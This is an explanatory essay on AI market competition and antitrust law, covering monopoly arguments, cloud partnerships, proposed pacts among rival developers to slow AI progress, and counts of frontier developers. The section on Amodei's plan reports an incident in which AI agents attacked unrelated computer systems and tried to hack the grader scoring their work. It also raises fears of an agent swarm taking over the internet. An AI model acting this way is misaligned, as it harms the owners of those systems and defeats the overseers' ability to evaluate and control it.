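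More broadly, they argue that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, a kind of learning by doing. A developer gives the model difficult problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematics questions. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Progress depends on engineers writing good problems and building good virtual environments for the model to practise in. By this argument, a company with ten million users could build better environments than one with 900 million.

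If this is right, the antimonopoly writers' data loop would matter much less. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, reports that Meta's assistant had less than 1 percent of the chatbot market in January 2026, even though Meta had put it inside WhatsApp, which gave it an enormous potential audience.

Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could become important again. An AI learning to do an electrician's work, for instance, might have to watch through a camera and direct a human's hands. Practice environments could also become a barrier to entry. A company pays to build them before it has any customers, and the essay gives no evidence that they are getting cheaper.

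The essay adds that AI products are not interchangeable. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and another for mathematics, so several companies can survive even if one is cheaper on average. This supports the view that no single company will monopolize the market, but customers who strongly prefer one product will also pay more for it.

### Profit as a reward for invention

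Even if a few developers do have market power, contrary to the argument so far, Goldstein and Salib would still hesitate to act. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on innovation and growth. As the essay presents their work, innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent. Patents rest on the same idea, rewarding inventors with a temporary monopoly.

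Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to this "sweet spot". About four companies compete at the frontier, where they might earn unusually high profits for a few months. Followers then offer something similar for little or nothing, and the leaders have to invent again. If a regulator capped those profits, the companies would have less reason to pay for the next model. Goldstein and Salib therefore recommend doing "nothing, at least for now", even about a natural monopoly in AI.

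They object most to treating AI developers as utilities, with a regulator setting the price and quality of a protected monopolist's product. They would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail, because even leading scientists disagree about how to improve AI. They also see a conflict within the antimonopoly programme, since utility regulation manages a monopoly while public funding for new developers is meant to create competitors. They doubt that public funding would achieve much when private investors already put in so much money, but they would support a government laboratory with a goal that the market neglects.

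The innovation argument is plausible, but the essay does not measure how much competition is best for innovation. Four leading firms might be the right number, too many, or too few. Competitors could also catch up too quickly. If they copy a $1 billion model before its developer has earned the money back, the developer has less reason to train another. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible economy in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1 percent as profit, while their early investors do badly. Customers would do very well, but the companies do not seem to earn the temporary high profits that were supposed to pay for innovation.

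### Partnerships and "precrime"

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends the partnerships between cloud companies and model developers that worry the FTC. He compares regulators who investigate such a young market to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

He answers the fear of leveraging with a classic objection from economists associated with the University of Chicago. Suppose a shoemaker will pay at most $100 for a machine and the leather to use in it, and competing suppliers sell the leather for $20. A company with a monopoly on machines can already charge $80 for one. If it also makes the shoemaker buy its leather for $30, it can get only $70 for the machine, so it gains nothing by extending its monopoly to leather.

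Barnett accepts an important exception. A company can profit from tying two products together if this keeps out a rival that is at least as efficient, which was the government's theory about Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows. He doubts that Microsoft could do the same through OpenAI, because their relationship is not exclusive. OpenAI has licensed its chatbot to Apple and bought computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In October 2025 Microsoft even gave up its right to match other cloud companies' offers to OpenAI. OpenAI has also sold ChatGPT to businesses for less than Microsoft charges for its competing products.

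Barnett sees the partnerships as a division of labour in which Microsoft supplies money and data centres and OpenAI supplies inventions. The result, in his view, is competition between ecosystems. Microsoft has OpenAI's models in its office software, Amazon offers Anthropic's models on its cloud, and Google can put its own Gemini models into search. He argues that if regulators blocked such deals, independent developers could not afford to enter, and the large platforms would build everything themselves.

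Goldstein and Salib say that entry is cheap, while Barnett calls it "highly capital-intensive" and defends the partnerships for that reason. Both could be partly right if it is cheap to copy last year's model but expensive to compete for this year's lead. But then the independent developers at the frontier depend on a few rich partners, which is close to what the antimonopoly writers complain about.

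The timing of Barnett's evidence also matters, because American, British and European authorities were already examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, before the companies loosened it in 2025. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want more suppliers, but regulatory attention may also have contributed, in which case early scrutiny did some good. Barnett does not always side with AI developers. He wants stronger copyright protection against them, which would make training data more expensive for new entrants.

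ICLE argues more generally for patience, because acting too early may suppress useful experiments in a market that nobody can predict. Waiting too long may let a company entrench itself through unfair conduct, but ICLE thinks regulators worry too much about this because they expect AI to develop as search and social media did. It points out that ChatGPT had about 86 percent of chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025 but about 65 percent in January 2026, largely because of competition from Google's Gemini. A rule against Google promoting Gemini in its own products might have protected ChatGPT's lead.

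ICLE calls these two risks symmetrical, but it does not estimate their size or how hard each mistake would be to undo. Stucke and Ezrachi think reopening a closed market is much harder than keeping it open. Goldstein and Salib cite the opposite worry, that regulation tends to long outlast the monopoly it was meant for. A general preference for waiting seems too broad, because a temporary duty to report investments would be easy to remove, while a break-up would not.

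### When only the best model will do

Goldstein and Salib limit their essay to general-purpose models. They say the markets for chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated, and take no position on how those markets will develop. They also leave out vertical integration, in which one company works in several layers of the industry, because its effects are hard to predict. Google's own chips, for example, have brought more competition to Nvidia.

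This is a reasonable way to keep an essay short, but it leaves out much of what worried Narechania and Sitaraman. Cheap training will not protect a follower whose chip supplier raises prices or whose cloud provider favours its own model. Goldstein and Salib concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the chain could capture the gains that competition between developers would otherwise pass on to customers, so their argument is not a defence of Nvidia or the large cloud companies.

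Even among models, a cheap substitute limits what the leading firm can charge only if customers are willing to use it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter never rose much above 25 to 30 percent, even though OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mainly took business from older Sonnets rather than from other companies. Programmers mostly bought models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones.

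Competition had only a limited effect on OpenAI's prices in 2025. According to Du, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its own reasoning model. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, still cost $10. OpenAI did not have to match DeepSeek's price, although it released GPT-5 at $1.25 later that year. Some customers pay high prices for the most advanced models, even if those prices may not last long.

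Whether a follower is good enough depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. No model can be more than 100 percent correct, so the cheap model eventually becomes almost as useful as the expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. That goal has no upper limit, so the best model can stay ahead indefinitely.

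Suppose the leader makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and the follower on 1.43 percent. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single step, but on a 100-step job that any mistake would ruin, the leader succeeds 37 percent of the time and the follower 24 percent. A business that needs such jobs done might pay a lot for the better model. Where people compete directly, as in trading or defending a network against hackers, last year's model could be nearly worthless against an opponent who has this year's.

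Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a developer can charge monopoly prices, but only for tasks that the newest models can do and no open model can. They treat this range of tasks as small and temporary. It could still account for most of the spending, especially if customers keep moving to harder tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the best capability available in 2023 fell about 1,000-fold, while the average price that buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Buyers seem to have spent much of the saving on better models.

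### A competitive market can still be dangerous

Goldstein and Salib make a good case that competition will keep prices down for ordinary uses of AI. But even if they are right about every customer, their argument is about market harm, as they acknowledge. In a footnote, they describe the risk of human extinction as a separate question, "orthogonal" to market power, and they call for government regulation of AI's serious risks by other means.

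Competition and safety are separate questions in law, but more efficient training affects both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how the company that spends the most reaches a new capability first. Later efficiency improvements bring that capability within reach of companies with smaller budgets, while the biggest spender moves further ahead. This is good for customers if the capability is writing software, but if it is helping to design a biological weapon, each improvement adds to the number of organisations that could misuse it or release it carelessly.

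If training costs fall at Epoch AI's rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years. An economist could reasonably conclude that its developer will not keep a monopoly. But if the model is dangerous, any organisation with $16 million and the necessary skills could build a similar one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that controlling such widely available capabilities may require the cooperation of many developers, or new ways to enforce rules through the chips themselves.

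## The case for letting rival developers agree to slow down

Cooperation among AI developers can break antitrust law. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly, a court might treat the deal like one between oil companies to pump less oil. Some safety researchers and AI executives therefore see antitrust law as an obstacle to safety. They want the government to let rival developers agree to slow down, which is almost the opposite of what the antimonopoly writers want.

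Supporters of such agreements argue that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would. In mid-2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

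In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for letting rival developers agree to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on September 12. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that alarmed him, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems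 unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing progress rather than halting it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are much better research subjects, and he argues that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

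Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows roughly eightfold in a year. If an agreement to slow down stretched each doubling to eight months, the same increase would take about two years. Customers would still see fast progress, and safety researchers would have an extra year.

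Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
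3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

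The waiver he describes would let companies talk about safety. It would protect those that compare notes on dangerous behaviour and then make their own decisions, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to limit how fast they all develop AI, which is the step the waiver is meant to support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" but differed on the waiver, writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

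### Sharing findings and limiting output

Competitors may lawfully work together on many things. Felstead lists several that could make AI safer, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, exchanging research methods and writing technical standards. He expects courts to judge most of this cooperation under the rule of reason and probably uphold it. Some of it already happens. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has arranged for its members to share information.

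Sharing safety information is dangerous when it also reveals a company's commercial plans. Suppose Google tells OpenAI that a new model helped testers plan an attack on a power grid, and explains how its engineers fixed the problem. OpenAI can now make its own model safer, and no customer is worse off. If Google adds that the fix will delay its release until March, OpenAI also learns that it can take until March without losing customers. Access to an unreleased model could reveal the same thing, even if nobody mentions a date. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why the 2025 tests covered only public models.

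An agreement to limit output carries much more legal risk. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements, like price fixing, under the per se rule. The usual reasoning is that when rivals sell less, customers pay more. If AI developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them.

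But the per se rule might not apply. In *NCAA*, universities had limited how many of their football games appeared on television. The Court used the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers could not easily rely on this exception, since they already sell models without any agreement on pace. They might have a better argument in Felstead's point that judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement.

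A lot depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after the developers have investigated the danger and met set safety thresholds. Felstead compares four versions:

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
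|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses if its own model or a rival's fails | Serious, though a company could argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | The developers sign a contract with each other | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |
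| Pausing by law | They obey a statute or regulation | None for the pause itself |

Using a mutual auditor may not avoid antitrust liability. Courts have long been willing to find an agreement among rivals that sign separate contracts with a common middleman, if each signs because the others do. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. An independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion would make the arrangement easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

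Companies that want a reliable pause would want written promises, prompt notice of failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. But Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement exists.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that gets close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

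### The engineers who would not bid

AI developers would defend an agreement to slow down by saying that it protects the public. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade its members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer on experience and reputation before discussing the fee. The federal government sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

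The society answered that price competition would tempt engineers to bid very low and then do poor work, which "would be dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether cheaper bridges were less safe. Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition leads to better goods and services, and the justices thought this applied to safety as well as price. Felstead quotes the Court's description of the society's argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition but not that competition itself is harmful, so an industry that believes it is an exception has to persuade Congress.

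This is a serious problem for the developers, because their argument has almost the same structure. They would say that competition pushes companies to release models before they are safe, so the companies should agree to compete less.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because an AI disaster could be catastrophic and would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing. Harm to outsiders does not distinguish AI much from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The possible scale of the harm does, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people a bad bridge might kill.

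Developers have a better defence for cooperating on testing and standards. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. If developers agree on a common test and publish the results, customers can compare products, and companies have a reason to compete on safety. This argument fits the rule of reason because it defends cooperation as a way to improve competition. It does little to justify an agreement that no company may train a more capable model before next summer.

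### Legal routes that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law, reduces the antitrust risk of cooperating on research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint ventures that qualify under the act. If the partners notify the Department of Justice and the FTC, they can also limit their liability to actual damages rather than triple damages. Suppose a court found that an agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. The companies would normally owe $720 million, but under the act they would owe $240 million.

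Felstead thinks joint safety tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify under the act. A pause, the kind of cooperation that most needs the act's help, probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict what a partner may sell or provide. He proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. The process would be public, limited in time and open to review.

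Companies can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not presently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favourable letter offers some reassurance, but the department can change its mind, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. When Felstead wrote in 2025, no leading AI developer had requested a letter. He suspects that they feared an unclear answer followed by an investigation.

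General guidance has the same weakness, and there is now little of it. In 2000 the two federal agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which included "safety zones" for harmless cases. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and the largest AI developers would have had trouble qualifying for it. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman. In February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones.

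Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC who now works at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, was among those who answered. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) worries that uncertainty about antitrust law will scare companies away from useful joint projects. He wants the agencies to promise that they will ordinarily leave AI safety testing, technical standards and research ventures alone. But he would not protect a "naked" agreement on output, meaning one that is not part of a larger productive project, so his proposal would not cover a pact to slow down.

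Rivals have much more freedom when they lobby. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if that law would reduce competition. In the first case, railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. Amodei and Altman can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit how fast their companies train models. The doctrine would not protect a private agreement between them to adopt that limit without a law.

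Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate. This may be the quickest way to protect a real pause, since Congress has already passed the statute, but it requires a president who wants the pause.

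Article 101(3) of the EU treaty exempts some agreements that restrict competition if they promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable and must not eliminate competition. The exemption suits joint safety research well, but companies that agreed to slow down would find it harder to show that their agreement promoted technical progress. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the tension between competition law and AI cooperation in 2021, with a focus on EU law.

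### The lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They ask for triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

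Stan explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and describe a deal that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was the offer and his competitors' replies were the acceptance.

They also use Amodei's request for a waiver against him. They argue that the request shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows the companies meant to go ahead anyway. If a court accepts this reasoning, it will perversely teach executives not to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

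The plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

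The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement and that they themselves lost something because of it, and both will be difficult. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as a conspiracy without further evidence. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, but if the companies spent those weeks comparing safety tests, the work was probably lawful. To show a loss, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the alleged deal. News outlets had reported no ruling on these points by early December 2026.

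Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and possible triple damages, and they may reasonably tell their client to stay out of the next safety meeting. Felstead warned about this effect in June.

### Washington's response

The companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration was hostile and saw the bid as an attempt to shield the companies from competitors. Fortune reported that President Trump had already rejected calls for AI regulation in social media posts and had described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

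Some senators had been more receptive. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that these senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before the public argument over Amodei's essay began. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. Congress was still working on that year's bill in early December.

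The administration accepted some of what Amodei wanted. On September 29, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

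Hiring an auditor does not limit what a company sells, so these commitments raise few antitrust problems. But if the companies used the Accord as an occasion to agree on pace, the White House's approval would not protect them from private lawsuits. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had worked together to prop up gasoline prices could not defend themselves by showing that federal officials had known and tacitly approved. A president can tell federal prosecutors to hold back, but cannot stop others from suing under the Sherman Act.

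### What the critics object to

Critics have good reason to be suspicious when competitors ask to compete less. Suppose four companies each spend $1 billion on a new model every six months, mainly because they fear losing customers to a rival's newer one. If they agree to release one model a year, together they save $4 billion a year, and none of them loses customers to the others. A company that cared nothing about safety would gladly sign. A judge who looked only at the agreement could not tell whether the companies had signed it out of caution or greed. The per se rule exists partly so that judges don't have to guess at such motives.

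A pact among four companies would let outsiders catch up, so the four would soon want the same limits and safety rules to apply to everyone. Industry-wide rules could make a slowdown more effective, but newcomers would be least able to afford compliance, which is the basis of the "moat" complaint and the problem Vipra and Korinek warned about.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an all-out race for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not worried enough to delay the public share sale the company was then preparing. He also thinks every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, which already carries out the tests and audits it wants the government to require.

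Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators might not be independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and backs them with the threat of large fines. AI evaluators would work at the company's offices with the company's permission. If they earned a fifth of what the company's engineers earned, many would eventually apply for a job there. If the company's backers paid them as well as the engineers, they would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which later collapsed in a huge fraud.

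A weakly monitored agreement to slow down could reduce competition without improving safety, because each company could skip the expensive precautions while facing less pressure from its rivals. Outside evaluators with no power to punish could still find and publish problems, but their oversight is a poor reason to ask customers to give up the protection of antitrust law.

Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse, but they would still allow safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides what they consider real leadership. Karpf favors public enforcement instead, citing former FTC head Lina Khan's view that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. None of them thinks the companies should decide the rules among themselves.

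Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulating AI directly, saying the major developers had already shown that they could not be trusted to put safety first. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the panel, so these informed opinions may not represent the profession as a whole.

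Guidance, the panel's favourite option, would do less than it seems. It could reassure companies that want to share test results, but most lawyers think that is already legal. It could not make an illegal agreement legal, because courts do not have to follow it. One expert doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all, since the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably rules this out. If that expert is right, more guidance will not make a pact to slow down lawful.

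### What a lawful slowdown would need

Under present law, companies could do a good deal of safety work together if they kept it apart from commercial decisions. Their safety researchers could share the dangers they find and ways to fix them, preferably through an independent body that removed release dates, prices and training schedules. The companies could also write technical standards with objective tests that newcomers could meet too. Each company would still have to decide for itself whether to delay a model, and would be free to release it even if its rivals held theirs back. This would spread knowledge of dangers quickly, but a company under commercial pressure could still ignore them.

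A new exemption for sharing information would make these exchanges safer, but it might not protect an agreement to pause. Felstead suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for "information or assistance" on the risks of frontier models. A company that warns a rival about a defect is clearly providing information, but it is much less clear that two companies provide "assistance" by both stopping training. Congress would have to mention pauses explicitly if it meant to allow them.

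An exemption for pauses would also have to specify what kind of danger permits a pause, who decides whether the danger is real, and when the pause ends. Otherwise companies could keep extending a profitable delay. The exemption would need to cover state antitrust law and private lawsuits as well as federal enforcement, or a case like *Buist* could still go ahead.

The simplest solution is for Congress to order the slowdown itself. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so section 1 would no longer be an obstacle. In the second part of his essay, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors, and would limit the pace of frontier progress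 more generally. Companies could do the first three without agreeing with competitors. The two limits on speed would be legally risky if competitors agreed to them privately, but not if Congress imposed them.

His description of the plan had also changed by then. In September he wanted frontier companies to coordinate on limits. In November he described the same step as governments and industry working together to "govern the pace of AI". Whether or not the lawsuit influenced the change, the second version is much easier to defend, but it depends on Congress, which had not yet passed a law governing that pace. Antitrust law leaves the government free to slow AI down, but it makes it risky for companies to do so together while they wait for legislation.

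## How many serious developers there are, and whether the number is growing

There are three, eight, twelve or 85 AI developers, depending on the definition, so people who say that developers are multiplying and people who say that a few firms dominate can both cite accurate counts. The debate is mostly about serious developers, meaning organisations able to train a model at the frontier or within about a year of it. There were at least nine of these in May 2026, judging by public test scores.

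### Firms that have held the top position

The strictest definition includes only firms that have had the best model. Demirer and colleagues tracked the highest score on an index of eight tests from October 2022 to December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. Anthropic and Google each led briefly in 2024 before OpenAI jumped ahead with o1. After that, the lead changed more often, with smaller gains in the top score.

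That makes three firms, or four with xAI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, xAI's Grok 4 led for four weeks in the summer of 2025, by 0.2 points. A lead that small means little, because Epoch AI's scores have margins of error of several points. When OpenAI overtook Google in December 2025, its lead was also less than one point.

No Chinese company is on the list. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

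This count is flat, since the three firms that led in 2024 also hold the top positions in late 2026. It would stay flat even if one of them permanently fell behind, because it includes past leaders. It also covers only models that outsiders can test. The OECD notes that Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, so the best model may not be publicly available.

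### The best model for the money

The OECD uses a more generous measure. For each month, it plots the quality of every language model, based on common tests, against the model's price per token. A model is on the "economic frontier" if no other model offers the same quality for less. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in the three years to April 2026.

Suppose one model scores 70 and costs $10 per million tokens, a second scores 50 and costs $1, and a third scores 45 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier. The third is not, because the second is better and cheaper. The second developer counts as much as the first, though it may be far from able to build a model that scores 70. So the rise from two to eight developers is good evidence that customers have more choice, but some of the eight may be on the frontier only because they sell a decent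 model very cheaply.

An earlier study, the OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025), found that better or cheaper models replaced about 30 percent of the models on this frontier each month. If that rate stayed constant, the average model would last 3.3 months, and 12 percent would remain after six. But Google can replace its own model on the frontier, which adds to the turnover without adding a competitor.

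The OECD also counted all developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding. Their number rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

### Developers with enough computing power

A third approach is to count the organisations that have trained a model with at least a certain amount of computation. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

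When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can estimate the figure with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. When a developer keeps these numbers secret, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

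By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold, from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). GPT-4 was the only one when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The count of developers is rising, but developers are never removed from it, so it still includes Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

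A fixed threshold gets easier to cross every year. Five of the 12 crossed it only with models no larger than GPT-4. Epoch AI points out elsewhere that regulators who use such thresholds will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the bar. If the bar were ten times higher, at 10²⁶, only xAI and Anthropic would have had a model on the 2025 list with an estimate above it, and the estimate for Anthropic's is speculative. (OpenAI and Google may well have had one too, but several of their newest models had no numerical estimate.)

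A count based on compute includes an oil company, but the bigger problem is that it leaves out Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of what GPT-4 used, yet the model scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2 also fall below the threshold.

### Developers within a year of the frontier

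Test scores come closer to measuring what people mean by a serious developer. In late May 2025, the best score on Epoch AI's index was 147.3, by OpenAI's o3. A year later, eight developers had a model above that score: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's V3.2 was just below it, but its newer V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the frontier, according to a US government evaluation, so DeepSeek counts as a ninth. There may be more, since some developers' models had no score. Only six of the nine are among the 12 that crossed the compute threshold.

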